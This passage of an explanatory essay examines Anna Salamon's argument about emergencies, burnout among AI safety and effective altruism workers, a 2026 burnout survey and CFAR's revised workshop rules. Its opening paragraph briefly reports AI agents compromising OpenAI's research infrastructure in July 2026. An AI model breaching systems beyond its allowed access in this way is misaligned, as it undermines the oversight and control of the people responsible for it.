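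Salamon's premise about maps therefore holds for the hardest part of the problem better than her premise about time does. But some urgent tasks have good maps. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while staff strengthened the defences. Working long days during those weeks would fit both of Salamon's principles, because the work was well defined and would be over soon.

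### Living faster or trying less hard

Some people in effective altruism conclude from short timelines that they should live faster. If AI will bring either abundance or extinction within about ten years, they argue, living at an ordinary pace is a kind of denial, and acting too late is far worse than the strain of hurrying. Someone who cares most about the long-term future may be glad to give up evenings at the pub for it. This is a serious argument for using time deliberately and dropping things done only out of habit, and to that extent it resembles Salamon's wake-up call. But it does not establish that living faster leads to better decisions, since a person can read more and work longer and still fail to choose what matters most.

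*A simple argument for trying less hard*, a forum post from June 2026, gives a reason for slowing down that does not depend on burnout. People who try to improve the long-term future are often unsure whether they are helping or doing harm. A badly designed law could make matters worse, and research meant to make AI safe can also speed up its development. Concern about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People who face this uncertainty need to judge their own work honestly, but trying very hard makes them more inclined to justify it and leaves them less room to question it. So, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

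The post names Salamon's essay as one of its closest precedents, but its argument adds the possibility of harm. In the earlier inequality, a wrong path merely wasted the effort. If it also does harm h, the sacrifice pays only when

p × s − (1 − p) × h > c

Suppose a path has a 50% chance of being right, would do 10 units of good if it is, and requires a sacrifice of 4 units. If a wrong path is harmless, the expected benefit is 5 units, so the sacrifice is worth making. If a wrong path does 3 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 3.5 and the sacrifice is no longer worth it. Short timelines do not remove the risk of doing harm, and they leave less time to correct a mistake.

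The weak point is the claim that effort distorts judgement. *A simple argument for trying less hard* supports it with personal experience, some speculation about how the brain handles beliefs and desires, and a footnote calling it well known in psychology, but cites no study. The post also doesn't say how much less hard anyone should try, and it acknowledges that arguments for trying harder might outweigh this one. One reader noted that questioning your own course can be a way of trying hard, and suggested that people instead put less force into "rocketing in a particular pre-determined direction". Under that version, someone could still work long hours, provided that they spent some of them finding out whether the project was a mistake.

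## Why do people in AI safety burn out, and what did CFAR change?

Salamon wrote that she was not sure why burnout was so common in AI safety and effective altruism. Her evidence that it was common came mostly from people she knew. Five had clearly told her that they had lost hobbies or interests because of these causes, and she thought two of them had a better chance than most of reducing AI risk. She guessed the same was true of about a quarter of the twenty or so less certain cases. If she was right, most of those who lost hobbies or interests were people whose sacrifice was, by her own reasoning, least likely to be worthwhile.

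### What a 2026 survey found

Four years later, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) summarised a survey of a somewhat larger group, about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The median respondent reported six different psychological problems, though few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

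Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, a self-improvement website whose team ran the survey. He discussed the survey with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He said that between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

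They were also volunteers. Clearer Thinking posted an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum for what appears to be the same survey, and told readers it was about the psychological challenges of such work. People who are struggling have more reason to spend ten minutes on a survey like that, although the most exhausted may have ignored it. Even with a random sample of 80, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so the true figure for burnout could be between 48% and 70%, and self-selection adds further error that nobody can calculate.

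Surveys of other demanding jobs have found similar figures. Mind, a British mental health charity, surveyed almost 700 mental health professionals in the National Health Service, and 65% said they had suffered burnout or emotional exhaustion. According to Civil Society's *burnout rife among younger charity workers survey shows*, 78% of the charity workers in another survey felt emotionally exhausted or burnt out at least sometimes. The three surveys used different questions, so their percentages can't be used to rank the professions. But they show that burnout can be this common among people who are not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

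The 2026 survey therefore can't show that urgency about AI causes burnout. It had no comparison group from outside these causes, and its headline figures combine people who fear AI with people who work on farm animals or global health. Comparing those groups would be a start, although people who work on farm animals may also feel they are in an emergency.

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which people check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. Those who had been in the field longer often alternated between working flat out and collapsing. This fits Salamon's account well, but therapists only see people who seek help. Some survey respondents instead became less anxious once they started concrete work on the problem.

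### Competing explanations

Salamon suspected that part of the problem was how claims of emergency spread. In a section she cut from the essay and posted as a comment, she compared them to chain letters, which promise good luck to anyone who passes them on. If people believe that fighting something is worth giving up an evening's leisure and trying their friends' patience, they will work to spread the message. She kept hearing such claims on Twitter and from Lyft drivers, mostly about things other than AI. People also make worse decisions when rushed, so a bad argument may spread further if it keeps them too alarmed to examine it.

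She stressed that none of this makes a particular alarm false, and that judging the alarm about AI requires looking at the evidence on AI. But she advised treating messages like "X is an emergency, so you must do Y" with roughly the caution people already apply to requests for money. Such a message contains two claims, that things are bad and that wearing yourself out on one action will help, and they are less likely to both be true than the first is on its own. She recommended examining the claims in an unhurried state of mind, several times a year if possible, and said that someone who has to act quickly can still check them afterwards.

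Ben Pace found this the most useful part of the essay. In his later review he wrote that it had substantially lowered his estimate of how many real emergencies there are. The same caution should apply to comforting messages, since tired people have reasons to share an essay in favour of hobbies whether or not it is right. The chain-letter theory also does more to explain why people hear so many alarms than why only some of those who believe them burn out.

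Pace blamed burnout among people he knew on their jobs. They had been under a lot of pressure with little power, management or resources, or they had acted on a promise of support and community that proved false. This is the most ordinary of the explanations, and it fits the health workers in Mind's survey, who named inadequate staffing among their main difficulties.

Salamon liked Pace's observation and added that she had heard people argue that managers should not spend time improving bad working conditions because AI risk was an emergency. Her two principles do not settle whether that is ever right, because they deal with what people give up in their own lives, and here managers make the decision while their staff live with the results. She also suspected, though she admitted this was harder to verify, that some newcomers half-deliberately avoid finding out whether the promised community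 exists, because the hope of it keeps them working. Pace thought such people were acting out a dream because reality seemed empty without it.

A commenter, james.lucassen, described how people can overwork without any pressure from a manager. In the marshmallow test, a child who resists eating one marshmallow now gets two later. He wrote that the test is reversed for someone who takes pride in working hard, because staying late feels virtuous at the time and the harm comes later. He had often worked late to get more done that day, even though it would obviously make the next day worse. Once he saw this, staying late began to feel like cheating, though he noted that he was still relying on his self-image to motivate him.

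Salamon recognised something similar in herself and called it "narrative addiction". She had chosen many of her actions because they fitted a story about how she mattered, which made it harder to enjoy leisure or friendships outside that story. Other people's approval can strengthen the habit. A commenter called RedMan wrote that every activist movement has members who want to be "hardcore", especially where status depends on how much people seem to contribute. Rodriguez told Greenberg in an 80,000 Hours conversation that she had always believed she wanted to work harder purely for impact, but that part of her wanted people to admire her for it.

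Laura B, another commenter, doubted that AI was the cause. Her impression was that people in these circles were prone to depression and often neglected themselves, and she asked whether they would have worn themselves out over any other issue too. Salamon replied that her own trouble with hobbies and friends, and other people's, had begun after they became worried about AI. That order counts against Laura B's suggestion, but not decisively, because someone becoming depressed may also become more receptive to frightening ideas. Salamon agreed that AI might still be an excuse and wanted a more detailed picture of the causes. The low rate of clinical disorders in the 2026 survey is also only weak evidence against depression as the main cause, because people whose depression was under control or in the past would not be counted.

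These explanations can all be true at once, and different ones may apply to different people. A study that followed the same people for several years, starting before they joined the field, could help tell the explanations apart.

| If this is the main cause | Such a study should find |
|---|---|
| Alarm that spreads from person to person | Burnout rises after alarming news even where hours and managers stay the same, especially among people who cannot explain the case for alarm themselves |
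| Bad jobs and broken promises | People recover when they move to a better-run organisation, without changing their minds about AI |
| Overwork that feels virtuous | People work late when nobody has asked them to, and feel guilty on days off |
| Earlier depression or self-neglect | Those who burn out were already low, or neglecting sleep and exercise, before they took AI risk seriously |

The autumn of 2026 would have been a good time for the first of these tests, because several forecasters suddenly began to expect powerful AI sooner. Greenberg and Rodriguez had recorded their discussion of the survey in June. But because the answers were anonymous, researchers cannot easily survey the same people again to see who has got worse.

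### Can fear last for years and still be useful?

Some commenters traced the problem to human biology. Noosphere89 argued that people's emergency response is "entirely broken" for AI, and wrote that in the environment where humans evolved, an emergency lasted a few days at most before a person either died or recovered. A danger that lasts for years keeps setting off the fight-or-flight response, which can't help with it.

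Valentine (CFAR co-founder Michael Smith) agreed that the fight-or-flight response does not suit long emergencies, but thought the mistake was using it for them. He compared it to walking, which is a fine way to visit a friend half a mile away. If the friend lives across the country, people walk to the computer and buy a plane ticket. Fight-or-flight is similarly useful for the rare moments when a few seconds or minutes matter. He thought that someone who is frightened for much longer either has not taken in the whole situation or is treating a distant danger as an immediate one. He also thought people could develop mental tools for long emergencies, as they had developed language and mathematics to go beyond their instincts, but Noosphere89 expected evolved instincts to prevail.

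Kaj Sotala objected that our ancestors may have had long emergencies too, since a famine or the rise of a rival faction within a tribe could last for months. Noosphere89 partly conceded the point. If Sotala is right, people may have inherited some ability to cope with long dangers, but this would not make a racing heart any more useful for research.

Later in 2022, Valentine made a much stronger claim in his own essay, that being in terror of the end of the world requires a kind of illusion. He compared the state to an addiction, in which thoughts about AI distract people from an older pain they cannot bear to feel. He wrote partly from experience, having come close to severe depression and suicide while caught up in these fears. He did not deny that AI was dangerous, but he saw almost no point in people working on the problem until they had dealt with this fear, or could at least notice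 it and stop it from directing them.

Several readers recognised themselves in the description. Others said they felt nothing of the kind but still expected AI to kill everyone. One commenter accepted that decisions driven by deep fear are often counterproductive, but rejected the choice between being cured and staying away. People can do good work while they gradually become calmer, and most important work in history has probably come from people who were partway through that process. Valentine's condition would also exclude many people whose fear does little harm to their work.

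Greenberg explained how checking the news can keep such fear going. A friend of his is afraid of flying even though he flies often, which ought to have reduced the fear. But before each trip, the friend studies the weather reports and cancels if the forecast is doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for someone who checks constantly. Rodriguez pointed out that existential risks, unlike flying, really are dangerous. But following every announcement about AI doesn't make anyone safer either, so she and Greenberg favoured choosing a few good sources and ignoring the rest. Rodriguez reports that Greenberg also suggests imagining a dial that sets how much fear you feel. Most people would turn it down but not off. This is a sensible way to think about how much fear is useful, though it doesn't explain how to reduce fear to that level.

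### The new rules at CFAR

Salamon's own remedy was to change how CFAR works. The organisation, which now calls itself "a Center for Applied Rationality" or aCFAR, resumed workshops in 2025 under new rules. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, the footnote that cites the emergency essay begins with her worry that she had put too much effort into getting large numbers of people to coordinate around the same beliefs, both at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI. Fear and urgency were not her main reason for rethinking CFAR.

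CFAR's most concrete change is that everyone who teaches or develops classes now works very part-time for hourly pay. Full-time staff did most of this work between 2012 and 2020. Salamon gives two reasons in *What's going on at CFAR?*. She thinks that part-time work is healthier for instructors, and that people who do not depend on CFAR for income or a sense of purpose can discuss more freely whether it should change or close. Yudkowsky had told her that this kind of teaching needs to be mixed with other work, but she had not believed him.

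A second rule is "No large costs without a feedback loop grounded in earned knowledge and caring". People who give CFAR their time, effort or money should have their own reasons to think it will help with something they care about, and should be able to check whether it does. The lives of staff and volunteers should get better, or at least no worse, in the short and medium term. They may try things that turn out to hurt, as long as CFAR learns from this and does not come to depend on it.

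Salamon explains the rule with chess. Players who make the moves that seem best to them find out from their opponent where their thinking was wrong, but they learn less when they play a friend's recommended moves, because the mistakes come from the friend's reasoning. She fears that people who work hard on someone else's theory of what will help with AI could do harm without learning much from it. She also fears that guests who get used to following strange instructions for the sake of a distant benefit will be easier for a cult leader to exploit.

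So aCFAR no longer asks staff or guests to sacrifice their well-being on the grounds that this will somehow help with AI risk. They should try a technique because it interests them, and continue only if they like the results they can see. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* lists a fee of $2,000 to $5,000 for most people, depending on income, and a refund for guests who ask for one because, two weeks after getting home, they don't think the workshop was worth it. CFAR offered refunds before, but they suit the new rule well.

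The change may cost CFAR money, because Salamon had no proven plan for replacing the donors who had supported the old CFAR because they were worried about AI. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she says that if the new approach cannot pay for itself, she intends to close CFAR rather than return to the old one. Selling its venue in Bodega Bay, California, would cover a few years of its current small budget. She planned to review the principles every three months and announce any changes, but did not promise to keep the principles.

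The feedback rule resembles her earlier advice about maps, since people who can see the results of their actions can correct a poor map before it does them much harm. She recommends the rule for organisations in general, even a neighbourhood bakery, where the baker knows by evening whether the bread sold. It would be hard to follow in AI safety, though, because an alignment researcher can find out whether an experiment worked but may never know whether it made a catastrophe less likely. If researchers made large sacrifices only where they could observe the final benefit, they might leave some of the most important work undone.

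### The first workshop and its critics

aCFAR held the first of two pilot workshops in California in November 2025, with the second planned for January 2026 near Austin, Texas. About two-thirds of the material was classic CFAR. Most of the rest was about applying rationality techniques without riding roughshod over the parts of a person that the techniques do not capture.

Salamon judged the November workshop very favourably. She felt relaxed around the guests, and another instructor, Jack Carroll, reported liking them for the first time instead of feeling "at war". The most popular activity was a three-and-a-half-hour session in which pairs took turns of about ten minutes to work on whatever they liked while their partner helped as directed. Similar exercises at the old workshops had left many people feeling hurried or attacked. She concluded that the old habit of doing things "to" guests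 seemed to be gone, and said doubt about this had been her main reason for hesitating to start again.

This is encouraging, but it is the organiser's view of one small workshop, in a post that asks for donations. Relaxed instructors and good exit surveys show that people enjoyed themselves, but they are weak evidence that guests will think more clearly a year later or that the staff will stay relaxed when money runs short. Salamon also wrote that her motives for running aCFAR "do and don't relate to AI safety", and promised to explain in a separate post. Her motives matter because her fear about AI had influenced which guests she valued at the old workshops.

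Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, applied his warning about duty of care to the new workshops too. Commenting on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, he argued that guests are vulnerable because they spend days away from home rethinking their goals and habits among instructors of higher status. He had seen certain people fail in this duty repeatedly, in new ways each time, and would give little weight to their assurances that they had changed. In June 2022 he emailed at least one of them to say they should stay out of any such project, and got no answer.

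Sabien had not been in contact with CFAR since 2019 and said he could not confidently predict what the new workshops would be like. One commenter objected that his refusal to give details left CFAR facing an accusation nobody could answer, and that readers might consider some of the incidents harmless if they knew what had happened.

Salamon acknowledged his opposition in *What's going on at CFAR?* and added that several old friends and colleagues had quietly doubted the plan too, though most of the people she heard from were pleased. Between 2014 and 2020, she wrote, public criticism made her panic because she thought her staff would lose heart, but she now wanted potential donors to know about the disagreement. She also announced that CFAR was considering bringing Valentine back as an instructor, seven years after it had said publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer role.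 She had worked closely with him for two years at a CFAR spin-off and found it "comfortable, wholesome, and generative", but she wanted anyone who objected to have the chance to withhold their money.

Part-time work may well keep instructors from becoming too tired to take an interest in their guests, as Salamon once did. It does much less to address Sabien's complaint, because a well-rested instructor can still put their own aims ahead of a guest's.
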